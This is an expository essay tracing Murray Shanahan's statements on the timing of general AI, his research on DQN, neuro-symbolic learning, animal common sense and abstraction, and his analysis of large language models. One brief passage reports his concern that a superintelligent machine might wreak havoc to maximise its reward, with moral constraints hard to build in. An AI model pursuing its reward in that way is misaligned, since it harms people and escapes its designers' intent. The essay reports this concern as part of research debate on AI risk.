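# Murray Shanahan on how close general AI is and what language models changed

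## Scenarios without a date: the 2015 book and his early statements

Murray Shanahan is Professor of Cognitive Robotics at Imperial College London and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. He has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1980s and has written about it for general readers, above all in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), a short book on what might follow if machines matched human intelligence. Interviewers have often asked him when that will happen. His answers up to 2018 ranged from a 2014 estimate of better than even odds within thirty years to a flat statement that nobody could know.

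Shanahan began in symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as sentences in a formal language and the machine reasons from them by rule. In *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), a Y Combinator podcast interview, he said he had more or less abandoned it by about 2000 because he did not think it was moving towards general intelligence. This was well before journalists began asking him when general AI would arrive. He turned instead to the brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and built computer models of it. *Research*, a page on his university website, describes a later move into machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Imperial College London's *Biography* dates his professorship to 2006 and his arrival at DeepMind to 2017. He also advised on the film *Ex Machina*, whose robot, Ava, became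 a stock example in his interviews.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Shanahan also calls general AI, means AI that can adapt to as wide a range of tasks and situations as a person can. Human-level AI, the book's term, means AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, whether or not it thinks as they do. In conversation he treats AGI and human-level AI as the same goal. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI, or enhanced human intelligence, overtakes ordinary humans and transforms society. In the academic article *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan describes the hypothesis as a sequence in which technological progress produces a human-level AI, that AI designs a markedly more capable successor, and a series of ever more intelligent machines follows. The sequence has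 no date, and Shanahan's position was roughly that the later steps were plausible but that he had no idea when the first would happen.

### Two routes to human-level AI

The book's publisher, Penguin Random House, says explicitly that the book aims to investigate a range of scenarios, not to make predictions. Shanahan accordingly takes a technology that someone might build, asks what building it would require, and works out what would follow if it were built. He considers two ways of reaching human-level AI: copying the brain and engineering a mind from scratch.

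Whole brain emulation, or copying the brain, assumes that physical processes in the brain determine human behaviour. If they do, a machine that reproduced those processes closely enough would reproduce the behaviour too. Perkowitz (2016) lays out the steps in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review of the book. A human brain has some 80 billion neurons, more than anyone can yet copy. A mouse brain has about 70 million, which existing computers could simulate, but engineers lack a map of the neurons and their connections. A complete map would give them a blueprint for an artificial mouse brain, which they could then enlarge to billions of neurons and equip with parts a mouse lacks, such as modules for language.

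In his 2020 Tech Human review of *The Technological Singularity*, John Wyatt writes that engineers might run the copy on custom chips that resemble brain tissue and connect it to a robot or to a virtual body in a virtual world. He also reports that Shanahan expected roughly mouse-level general intelligence to become feasible in the near term. This is close to a forecast, but it gives no year and does not cover human-level intelligence.

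Perkowitz objects that nobody understands how firing neurons give rise to inner experience, but he rightly sets this aside because the argument concerns only what the copy would do. The upgrade from mouse to human is the weaker part of the argument. Shanahan held that the obstacles to building a brain were technological and not conceptual. That is defensible for a faithful copy of a human brain, because one can duplicate a mechanism without understanding it. But a mouse brain with language modules has no original to copy, so its designers would need a theory of cognition to know what to add, as well as better scanners and chips. By Perkowitz's account, Shanahan did recognise that the argument relied on unspecified future breakthroughs.

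The other route, which Shanahan calls "Engineering AI", means producing the same results as a human brain on an ordinary computer without copying the neurons. Virtual Humans' *Uploads and Emulations*, a companion blog to a book on digital people, rates this the more realistic approach for the near future. But the engineers have no blueprint to follow and must work out what intelligence consists of.

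Shanahan described some of what general AI would need in a16z's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a podcast from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It would need a model of how the world behaves, so that it could try out an action in imagination before taking it, which he calls inner rehearsal. DeepMind's DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari video games, could not do this. It learned which actions had worked well in which circumstances, but never worked through a scenario. General AI would also need experience from which to build the model. Ten years earlier, Shanahan would have said that intelligence inherently needs a body, but by 2015 he was less sure. In his book that year, he used the phrase "vicarious embodiment" for an alternative in which a machine without a body learns from how people use theirs, for example by drawing on the many online videos of people picking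 things up and moving around.

Shanahan thought there might be "something special this time" about machine learning, and credited cheap computation, much more data, and several small improvements to the algorithms. Methods that had done poorly with 10,000 examples worked extremely well with 10 million. But he also thought the learning components would have to be part of a larger architecture, and that nobody had yet combined learning with rehearsal satisfactorily.

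### Why the next step could be fast

Shanahan argued that superintelligence would "almost inevitably" follow human-level AI, however long that took to arrive, and that the transition could be very rapid. Much of the argument concerns hardware, which could let an AI of merely human quality outpace people without any new idea about intelligence. A brain in silicon does not need to eat or sleep, so it can work around the clock. Its signals take nanoseconds while a neuron's take milliseconds, a ratio of about a million, although faster signals do not by themselves make thinking a million times faster. Its owners can also expand, copy and tune it. In a passage that Tech Human quotes, Shanahan notes that people already improve their performance with caffeine, and that engineers could simulate such a drug's effect on an artificial brain without the side effects, then adjust settings that no drug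 can reach.

Designing AI is intellectual work, so a human-level AI could do it, and each improved system could help design the next, creating a feedback loop. On the a16z podcast, Tom Standage, deputy editor of The Economist, objected that a system twice as good might be 256 times harder to build. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes 256 times as much work as the last, and that each new system works twice as fast as the one before. Each doubling then takes 128 times as long as the last, and there is no intelligence explosion. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, it takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. The outcome depends on how much more work each doubling takes, which nobody has measured. Shanahan agreed with Standage that self-improvement need not be exponential, but maintained that a human-level AI would be able to improve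 itself. He wanted to remain "kind of neutral" on the singularity as a whole.

When the book came out in 2015, Shanahan told Imperial College London that the potential consequences of human-level AI were so great that people needed to start talking about them even if it was decades away. He had begun writing a couple of years earlier, when only a few people knew the basic arguments, even within AI. His account of the technology also supports starting early. If superintelligence could quickly follow human-level AI, most of the time to prepare comes before human-level AI exists. Preparation is also hard, because a superintelligent machine might wreak havoc to maximise its reward, and he considered the obvious remedy, writing moral constraints into the reward, surprisingly difficult to implement.

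Since he could not say which future was coming, he proposed on the podcast to set out "a whole tree of possibilities". The branches depend on whether the AI is human-like, has a body, is conscious, and improves itself exponentially. For each branch, he wanted to ask what would steer events that way and what the implications would be. He attached no probabilities to the branches. Neither the publisher's description nor the reviews by Perkowitz and Wyatt mention a date or odds for human-level AI from the book. Perkowitz got the impression that Shanahan gave little reason to expect superintelligence in our lifetime, but this is the reviewer's inference, and it fits poorly with what Shanahan had told a journalist the year before the book appeared.

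### What he said about dates, 2014 to 2018

In July 2014 Shanahan put the chance of human-level AI within the next 30 years, or by 2044, at "better than fifty-fifty". TechRadar published the remark in *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, and *Outreach*, Shanahan's own list of media appearances, dates the interview to 9 July. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the expert surveys of the period and found only one free of obvious selection problems, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of the hundred most cited living AI scientists. The median date they gave for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, and the mean was 2072. Shanahan was somewhat more bullish than that, but his view was not eccentric. The basis for his odds is less clear, because he said in the same interview that he didn't think anybody really knew what the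 missing pieces were. He suspected that evolution had discovered a "trick" which researchers were not yet making the most of, so his estimate in effect depended on somebody finding it in time.

That December Stephen Hawking warned that AI could spell the end of the human race, and BBC News asked Shanahan for a response. Shanahan said that AI researchers were not seriously worried about the danger, that the public was far more concerned, and that the right level of worry was "probably in-between those two extremes". He also thought it would be good for his colleagues to start considering the questions Hawking had raised.

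*Ex Machina* reached British cinemas in January 2015, and Shanahan sounded more cautious in interviews around its release. He told The Sunday Post that he saw no real prospect of anything like Ava in the next ten years or so, but "quite a good chance" of human-level AI within 100 years. This was consistent with the better than even odds for 30 years that he gave TechRadar, though readers of the two would have formed very different impressions. The Sunday Post's question may have influenced his answer, since the paper had asked how long the human race had left and he was responding to coverage that made AI sound imminent. In the same month he told Imperial's student newspaper, Felix, in *Artificial intelligence with a consciousness* (2015), that robotics could deliver Ava's body in 10 or 15 years but that her consciousness required "a couple of conceptual breakthroughs", for which he gave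 no date.

In July 2015, the entertainment magazine The Escapist quoted him as saying that the first human-level AI "might be decades away". Its writer also reported that some roboticists expected the singularity by mid-century and that Shanahan suspected it might take longer. This second report is thin evidence that he had changed his mind since 2014, because it is the writer's paraphrase and the article uses "singularity" to mean the birth of machine consciousness, which is not what Shanahan means by it. In September, speaking to Imperial about the book, he referred only to the possibility of human-level AI "some time in this century".

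His list of appearances includes four more from 2015 in which he may have named a year or odds: The Guardian on 26 June, Business Insider on 22 and 28 October, and The Washington Post on 3 November. The 28 October interview was on "Predictions about the Future of AI". The list gives only dates and topics, so it doesn't show whether he did.

In the a16z podcast that November, Shanahan declined to estimate when general AI would arrive. Researchers did not know how to make general intelligence, he said, and "we don't know when we're gonna know how to make that". Two months later, at a symposium at New York University, he described two mistakes that he attributed to the media and the public. *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016), a report on the event by a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, records them as thinking that human-level AI was only a couple of years away, and thinking that it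 would never happen or was too far off to need much thought. (Wyatt found the same two mistakes described in the book.) Tegmark judged that Shanahan had expressed the consensus at the event, but it was loose enough to include both Bart Selman of Cornell, who said that a good number of AI researchers could see systems covering 90% of human intelligence within a few decades, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who cautioned that human-level AI might be quite far off.

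Shanahan explained his reluctance to give a date most fully in the Y Combinator interview of June 2017. One popular way to forecast AGI is to plot the growth of computing power and read off the year when it reaches an estimate of the brain's capacity. Shanahan accepted, for the sake of argument, that computers might match the brain by 2020 or 2022, though he noted that people disagree about how to count the computing power of a single neuron or synapse. But he argued that engineers would still have to know how to use that power to produce intelligence, and that this would require "probably an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs". This is a good argument against reading a date off the graph, but it does not show that the date is distant, because the number may be small and breakthroughs can come in quick succession. He also thought that some generality had already been achieved. He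 called DQN "in a sense one of the very first general intelligences", since it learned many different games from scratch.

In 2018 he spoke at Schrödinger at 75, a conference in Dublin hosted by Trinity College, and told the audience that AI still lacked the common sense of a child. He said that general AI, by which he meant a more human-like intelligence that could adapt to different situations and tasks, would first require a number of conceptual breakthroughs, so people who worried about its safety did not need to panic "just yet". According to The Irish Times' *Machines won't be taking over yet, says leading robotics expert*, he also said that it was "impossible to know" when general AI might be achievable. The article does not mention the odds he had given four years earlier. His reassurance is hard to reconcile with his view that the date was unknowable, because it depended on his guess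 that the breakthroughs were not about to arrive.

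## What he thought machines lacked: common sense, abstraction and a body

In interviews Shanahan rarely said which conceptual breakthroughs general AI needed, but he was much more specific in his technical papers from 2016 to 2022. There he started from the faults of DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, and traced most of them to its inability to recognise that a new situation resembles an old one when the two look quite different.

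### What DQN could and could not do

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes how DeepMind connected a reinforcement learning algorithm to a deep neural network that worked directly on colour images of the screen. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the major achievement as getting from pixels to joystick actions with no hand-crafted step. The program had the screen, the score and a set of controls. It had to find out what the controls did, and nobody told it what a ball or a spaceship was.

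The Q in the name stands for a function Q(s, a), the program's estimate of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. A program with good estimates can play well by always choosing the action with the highest one. It starts with bad estimates and corrects them as it plays:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the move just earned, s′ is the new situation, and "max" selects the best action available there. The discount γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the program valued a move at 5, the move earned 1 point, and the best next move is worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the old estimate should have been 1 + 9 = 10, so the program raises it part of the way from 5 towards 10. In a very simple game, the program can keep these values in a table. An Atari screen can show far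 too many pictures for that, so DQN used moves drawn at random from a store of past play to train a neural network to compute the values from the image.

In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective on his own work, Shanahan says that DQN had a huge impact on him because it was the first AI system "with a degree of generality". DQN could be set to learn any game, whatever its rules, pictures and controls, though it might not succeed. This generality mattered to him because he took intelligence to be the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, a definition he gives in *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), a talk published by the online magazine Edge.

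Then he got DQN running in his laboratory at Imperial and watched it learn. It took a couple of hours to play a decent game of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. At Space Invaders, Shanahan recalled, the little gunship flickered around "for hours and hours being utterly useless" before it became really good. A person plays reasonably well after a few dozen games, whereas DQN needed tens of thousands to reach any competence. If someone changed the colours or sizes of the objects, DQN in effect faced a new task. What it had learned from Breakout didn't help it play Pong, though a human novice quickly sees that both games involve a paddle and a ball.

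These faults are consistent with his praise, because the generality he admired was in the learning procedure. Each trained network could play only one game, and the engineers wiped it and started again to teach it another. Later systems played many more of the games well (one from 2020, mentioned in the textbook, succeeded at 57), but this does not by itself show that skill at one game carries over to another. Shanahan thought that DQN lacked the understanding people bring to a game, which they see in terms of objects, movements and little rules about what follows what. This led him to return to symbolic AI, which he had abandoned more than ten years earlier.

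### Joining a neural network to symbols

In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) also complained that systems like DQN merely reacted to what was on the screen, without planning or reasoning about causes, and that the reasons for their choices were hard to extract. Symbolic AI was strong on both counts. Its sentence-like representations also have parts that a program can recombine without limit, so knowledge from one task can be used in another. But programmers had to write the symbols by hand, and the symbols got their meaning from what the programmers had in mind rather than from contact with the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. The paper proposed that a neural network learn the symbols from raw images and a symbolic program use them to choose actions.

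Marta Garnelo, then Shanahan's PhD student, built a prototype and tested it on a toy game. The player is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. Touching a cross earns a point, touching a circle loses one, and the object then disappears. Depending on the version, the objects start in the same grid every time or in random positions.

The prototype works in three stages. A small neural network, trained on 5,000 random images of objects such as crosses and circles, picks out the pixels that represent objects and sorts the objects into types by comparing how it responds to each one. The output is a list of the objects' types and positions.

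Next the system works out which object in one frame is which object in the following frame. It scores each possible match by

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

where d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the one type turns into the other, and ΔN is the change in the number of neighbours. The researchers set the weights w by hand. A match scores well if the object has hardly moved, has a plausible type and has kept its surroundings. The system then discards absolute positions and records only how nearby objects have moved relative to each other.

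The last stage applies the reinforcement learning rule given above, but with a separate table of values for each pair of object types. If a cross lies just above the player and a circle just to the right, the plus-and-cross table gives a high value to moving up and the plus-and-circle table gives a low value to moving right. The program adds up the values for each action and picks the action with the highest total, so anyone can check the tables to see why it moved up.

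Garnelo and her co-authors compared this system with DQN by measuring what share of the objects each collected were crosses. A player that ignores the difference between crosses and circles scores about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | DQN | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | 100% | about 70% |
| Random positions | Random positions | about 50% | about 70% |
| Fixed grid | Random positions | about 50% | about 70% |

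DQN scored perfectly on the grid because the layout never changed and it quickly discovered that moving diagonally downwards collected only crosses. That route was useless once the objects moved. The hybrid had learned something about crosses and circles that held wherever they were, and on the random layouts it needed only 200 training rounds of 100 moves each to find an effective strategy.

The comparison favoured the hybrid, though. Its designers had built in the assumptions that objects persist, that things which look alike behave alike, and that nearby things matter most, while DQN had to learn everything from pixels. The hybrid's total also excludes the 50 rounds' worth of images used to train its first stage. DQN got only 1,000 rounds, or 100,000 moves, so the experiment shows that it was slower at the random game, not that it could never learn it. Garnelo and colleagues suspected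 that DQN would never master the random game from practice on the grid, but they had not run the test long enough to confirm this. And 70% is not a high score for such a simple game. The prototype, which the paper calls "just a first step", does show that the right assumptions about objects can save a great deal of learning. It doesn't show where a machine would get such assumptions in a world more complex than one of crosses and circles.

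### The trouble with training symbols end to end

A central tenet of symbolic AI is that intelligence comes from manipulating abstract representations whose parts stand for objects and relations. In *Reconciling deep learning with symbolic artificial intelligence*, Garnelo and Shanahan (2019) argued that if this is correct, deep learning needs networks that can discover objects and relations in raw data and represent them in a form that later stages can use. A network that represents "above" separately from the things that are above one another can reuse that representation for a ball and a paddle or a cup and a table. It should then need fewer examples, keep working when colours change and transfer its skill to new tasks.

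The argument depends heavily on the "if". Even if people reason with objects and relations, a network might get the same benefits from representations that aren't neatly divided that way.

Symbols were also hard to combine with deep learning in practice. Engineers train a deep network by working out how a small change in each connection would alter the error, then adjusting all the connections slightly to reduce it. Training a whole system this way requires every step to be differentiable, which roughly means that small changes in the input produce small, smooth changes in the output. Symbols don't change smoothly, because something either is a cross or it isn't. The 2016 prototype had avoided the problem by training its stages separately and using thresholds that the researchers chose by hand.

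Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, tried to solve this problem with a network called PrediNet. PrediNet spreads its attention over the image in varying degrees instead of making an all-or-nothing choice of object, and this keeps the whole network differentiable. It selects 32 pairs of objects this way and compares each pair along 16 learned dimensions. One can read each result as a simple proposition that the two objects differ by a certain amount in a certain respect.

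The team tested it on small pictures of coloured shapes, where the task was usually to say whether some relation held among them. The test pictures used shapes and colours not seen in training. PrediNet was the only one of five designs to score above 90% on every task. In one task the shape in the top row had to appear again in the bottom row beside two different shapes. PrediNet got about 95%, the best rival got 84%, and multi-head attention, the central mechanism of the transformer networks behind today's language models, got about 54%, barely above chance. That last result came from a small network trained on simple pictures, so it is weak evidence of what attention can do at scale. The researchers also put PrediNet into a strong Atari-playing agent. Over 57 games the new agent did about as well as the original with 69% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

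Shanahan later set out the benefits that compositional representations ought to bring, then added, "Well, that's the theory, anyway." In practice, he wrote, it is hard to make a network organise what it learns compositionally while keeping every step differentiable. He described PrediNet as one of his group's best attempts.

### Common sense before language

Speaking in Dublin in 2018, Shanahan said that AI lacked a child's common sense, did not understand simple abstract concepts such as a room or a place, and was poor at trying out new actions or ideas. The Irish Times quoted him as saying, "It is not good at being innovative." He pointed to medical diagnosis systems that did not know what a person is and to autonomous vehicles that did not really know what a car is. The same year he told Edge that researchers were "a long way" from human-level AI.

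Shanahan held that a program could label a photograph of a room without knowing what a room is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Lucy Cheke of Cambridge and two other colleagues, uses the example "the falling rock smashed the bottle". To understand this phrase, one has to know what a rock is, and so what an object is. One also has to understand motion and space to know what falling is, and causality to connect the fall with the smashing. Many animals have some grasp of all this without any language, so the paper treats it as the layer on which human common sense and language rest. Shanahan calls this layer foundational common sense, and it includes concepts such as object, path, obstacle, container and support.

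A few principles of this kind apply to many everyday situations. One is that the surface of a solid object is a barrier to other solid objects. This explains why a squirrel has to crack a nut to eat the kernel, why a person has to open the fridge to get the food, and why a container can carry things without losing them. An agent that grasped the principle could cope with containers unlike any it had met before. The paper uses the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordances" for what an object lets an animal do with it. Perceiving something as an object means knowing straight away that one can push it, look behind it or perhaps find something inside it.

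This kind of understanding is hard to tell from habit, a problem that researchers who study animals have long faced. In one experiment, rooks had to get food out of a clear tube by pulling a stick. If they pulled it the wrong way, the food fell into a trap. Birds can learn this by trial and error, so the experimenters then rearranged the parts of the tube. Some rooks succeeded within a few trials, which suggested that they had understood how the trap worked. In another test, an animal watches someone put food in one of several cups and then swap the cups around. To choose correctly, the animal has to know that the hidden food still exists and has moved with its cup.

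Shanahan and his co-authors proposed giving such tests to AI agents in simulated 3D worlds, where touching a green sphere takes the place of eating. An agent should train on quite different tasks and then pass the animal test without further training. This is a demanding standard, but the toy game shows why he wanted it. DQN scored 100% on the fixed grid by following a route, without learning anything about crosses. Shanahan and his co-authors report that agents of the time often relied similarly on correlations between pixels, and they write that it was "far from clear" that any existing design could acquire a concept as abstract as a container. The abstract of a March 2021 talk, published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, still lists common sense as one of the major obstacles to general AI.

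### Why he thought a body mattered

Shanahan's case for embodiment begins with biology. Brains evolved to move animals around so that they could find food and mates and avoid predators. In *The Brain and its Embodiment*, an interview with Richard Bright from when he was writing his singularity book, Shanahan said one can argue that even our highest intellectual achievements are grounded in the ability to handle objects in a complex world. By a body he then meant a robot body or something like it, a definite physical object that senses the world, acts on it and senses the results. But he would not say that AI necessarily needed one, since the "vicarious embodiment" of his book might do instead.

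A few years later he sounded surer that a mind needs a body, but less strict about what kind. In *Living in a virtual world*, a profile published by Imperial College London, Welford describes him as "pretty sure" that one cannot build a mind without a body, but quotes him as saying that the body can exist in a games world. His laboratory had by then run the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents moved through a virtual arena of boxes and walls to reach food. He told Welford that AI which had learned enough words was "talking before it can walk", and that it would not reach human-level intelligence until it could transfer knowledge between domains, as humans do by interacting with the physical world.

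That last remark contains two claims, that general intelligence requires transfer and that transfer requires a body. The first is plainly true if general intelligence means coping with a wide range of unfamiliar situations. It is much less obvious that transfer requires a body, because the biological evidence only shows how animals became intelligent, and a machine might become intelligent in another way, as Shanahan had allowed when he talked to Bright. The 2020 paper also cites GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained purely on text and which struggled with common-sense inferences that people find easy. Shanahan and colleagues suggested that the lack of grounding was arguably "an insuperable barrier" to such systems ever fully matching humans at these inferences. But the failures of one generation of models are weak evidence for such a barrier, and Shanahan later granted that models without bodies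 can perform impressive feats of abstraction.

### Seeing similarity

*Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Shanahan wrote with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, contains his fullest account of what machines lacked. Mitchell has long worked on analogy, and the two argue that the basic operation in abstraction is analogy-making, or "seeing similarity", which means noticing that two things are alike in some respects and concluding that they are alike in others. Someone who sees a likeness among several things can form a concept of them, recognise a new instance, and use the concept to infer something about it. Shanahan and Mitchell use "abstraction" for all of these operations together.

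Their example is Josie, who is five. She goes to nursery by car with her mother and walks to the shops with her father. From these trips she forms the concept of a journey, which includes a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination, but not the colour of the car. When she plays a computer game in which she must fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she knows to look for a means of transport, and wonders whether the unicorn will carry her.

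Shanahan and Mitchell also cited a study that compared AI agents with children aged six to ten on tasks from the Animal-AI competition. In one task, food sat out of reach on top of a pillar, and the player had to push a tall box into the pillar to knock the food off. The children's tutorial had included no objects on pillars, yet 42% of the children, and 60% of the ten-year-olds, solved the task. None of the AI agents did. Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledged that the children had years of experience of poking things with other things, while the agents knew only a sparse virtual arena. The result therefore cannot show how an agent with comparably rich experience would have done. Shanahan and Mitchell were impressed that the children could map their experience onto such an unfamiliar scene at all.

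They sketch how a machine might do the same. It would have one template for getting hold of something out of reach and another for pushing one thing with another. It would fill the slots in each template with whatever is in the scene, here the sphere, the box and itself, and then join the templates into a plan. They call this "purely speculative". Nobody knew how to build such a system, partly because of an old problem. A slot that can hold anything is easy to write into a computer program but hard to build into a network in which every step must be differentiable.

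Shanahan and Mitchell wrote that knowing how to give agents this capacity would remove a major obstacle to AGI. None of the techniques they reviewed, even in combination, amounted to a blueprint for doing so. But they also raised the possibility that nobody would have to design the mechanism, because a large enough transformer trained on enough human writing might develop a general-purpose one by itself.

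## What GPT-3 and its successors changed

A language model had already surprised Shanahan by the time he and Mitchell raised that possibility in 2022. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work on his university website, Shanahan writes that the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, "got my attention". GPT-3 could write convincing stories, poems and news items, and it could also pick up a pattern from a few examples and continue it, which researchers call in-context learning. He would not have expected that ability to come from training a network simply to predict words, even on a very large amount of text.

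He wrote this recollection after ChatGPT came out. In a 2020 publication, he and his colleagues cited GPT-3's failures at common sense. The two reactions are compatible, because a model may complete patterns well and still not understand what happens when a rock hits a bottle.

### Predicting the next token

Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, explain prediction with the words "Once upon a time". Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

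P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Suppose the model gives "there" a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest among thousands of other words. The program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, probably gets "there", adds it to the text and runs the model again on "Once upon a time there". After a few more rounds the text might read "Once upon a time there was a fierce dragon".

The probabilities come from training on real text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average penalty over an enormous number of passages.

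On the Santa Fe Institute's 2024 podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 3*, Shanahan explained why next-token prediction can be much more than a better autocomplete. His example was a text in which two chess masters call out their moves and the next word is Garry Kasparov's move. That move will be very good, so a model would in effect have to simulate Kasparov to predict it well. In the same way, a good enough model can turn a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people into next-token prediction. Shanahan said this was obvious once someone pointed it out, but that he would never have thought of it ten years earlier.

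The chess example shows that perfect prediction would require great skill, but not that training will ever produce that skill, since a model could cut its penalty considerably just by learning which moves are common. Whether larger networks and more text would improve prediction much beyond that was an empirical question, and GPT-3 was early and striking evidence that they would.

### Learning from the prompt

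Before GPT-3, engineers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and left the network's weights unchanged.

Shanahan's example uses made-up words. The prompt has two complete lines, "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by the unfinished line "crick, crack ->". The most likely continuation is "cruck". Each line has the form XiY, XaY -> XuY, and in the last one X is "cr" and Y is "ck". He attributes this ability to the many lists in human text whose items share a form. A model that can continue whatever form it is given will predict such text better than one that can't, so training favours a general skill at completing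 patterns, even though that skill isn't an explicit goal.

X and Y can stand for almost anything, a flexibility that Shanahan and Mitchell had found hard to build into a network. GPT-3 could switch tasks when given a new prompt, without the retraining that DQN needed when the colours in a game changed. This impressed Shanahan, who had spent years trying to design such flexibility in.

OpenAI's researchers were less surprised. GPT-2, the previous model, had shown a weak version of the ability, scoring only 4% on one set of questions, and they suspected that the ability would grow with the model's size. They made GPT-3 ten times larger than any comparable model, with 175 billion parameters. On a trivia test it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. But Brown and colleagues left open whether the model really learned a new task from the prompt or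 recognised one it had met in training. The difference matters for general AI, which has to handle tasks that nobody has prepared it for. Shanahan and Singler point out that what a chatbot of early 2024 learned in one conversation affected only that conversation, though they add that this was no limit in principle and that newer releases had begun to address it.

Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist who appeared on the same podcast, suspected that LLMs learn "something much dumber" than people do, closer to looking up near matches, and so fail when a problem differs too much from the training data. Later evidence on language counts against this. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with random nonsense and found that models could often still recover the meaning. One model turned "He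 dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Looking up familiar phrases would help little with that sentence, since the model had to work from its structure.

### Does a chatbot know where Burundi is?

Shanahan admires what prediction can do, but he also holds that an LLM is an "exotic mind-like entity". It can talk like a person, though it did not learn language as a person does. A child learns the word "cat" while looking at cats, among people who are talking about them, whereas an LLM learns it from text alone. Shanahan told the Santa Fe podcast that he chose "mind-like" partly because he did not want to commit to calling these systems fully fledged minds.

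He worked this out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), which he first posted in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. There he considers whether people should say that such systems know, believe or think. He begins with the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which looks like a question about history. The model computes which words are likely to come next in human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation. It completes "Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire" by the same process. It matters to the user that the first answer is true of the real world and the second only of a novel, but that difference plays no part in the model's basic operation.

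People often describe machines as if they had minds, and usually this does no harm. Someone who says that a phone "thinks we're in the car park" doesn't expect to reason with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Shanahan had no objection to it as shorthand, but he thought LLMs had become so convincing that people would take it literally.

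He then compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Alice asks her friend Bob and BOT, a simple chatbot, and both reply that it is Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, wants to tell her something, and could look at a map or argue the point if she doubted him. BOT consists of an LLM and a program that manages the turns of the conversation. The program precedes Alice's question with a hidden introduction that presents the exchange as a script between a user and a clever AI agent, and the LLM continues the script.

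Here Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it. The bare model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, and it does nothing until some program runs it. He considers it a category mistake to credit this function with beliefs. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true. He thinks it is reasonable to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, but says one as simple as BOT does not, because it cannot check what it says against the world.

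The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words and knowing facts are different things, but a network might still come to represent facts because they help it predict words. Shanahan concedes a lot to this objection. He accepts that training might well discover mechanisms that nobody anticipated, and he is happy to say that a model "encodes" knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains. But he replies that, whatever goes on inside, the bare model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. On this view, belief depends on contact with the world rather than on ability, so a system could outdo every geographer and still not have beliefs in his full sense. We can therefore infer very little from the argument about how capable LLMs can become or how soon general AI might arrive.

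### What would bring it closer to belief

Since the obstacle is a lack of contact with the world, engineers can reduce it by connecting the model to other components. Shanahan considers several such additions, including a system that might regularly consult Wikipedia and correct its model when the two disagree. It is then more tempting to say that the system has beliefs, though he notes that a person who looks something up does more than revise a model of word sequences.

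Some models also take in images, and can label a picture of a dog. But such a model may have learned only that the word "dog" goes with certain features of pictures, and might apply it to a picture of an empty kennel. Shanahan thought saying that a system has beliefs would be less problematic if it made guesses about a picture, checked them, perhaps with a person, and was trained further to stop repeating the false ones.

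A language model can also be connected to a robot body, as in SayCan, a system from 2022. If a user asks for help with a spillage, the LLM scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action is at that moment, and the robot attempts the one with the best combined score. This ties words to perception and action, but Shanahan remained cautious because SayCan's language model had learned from text alone and the robot used language for very little.

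The distinction between model and system matters for ability as well as for belief. Anyone who judges what AI can do from the language model alone will underestimate it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

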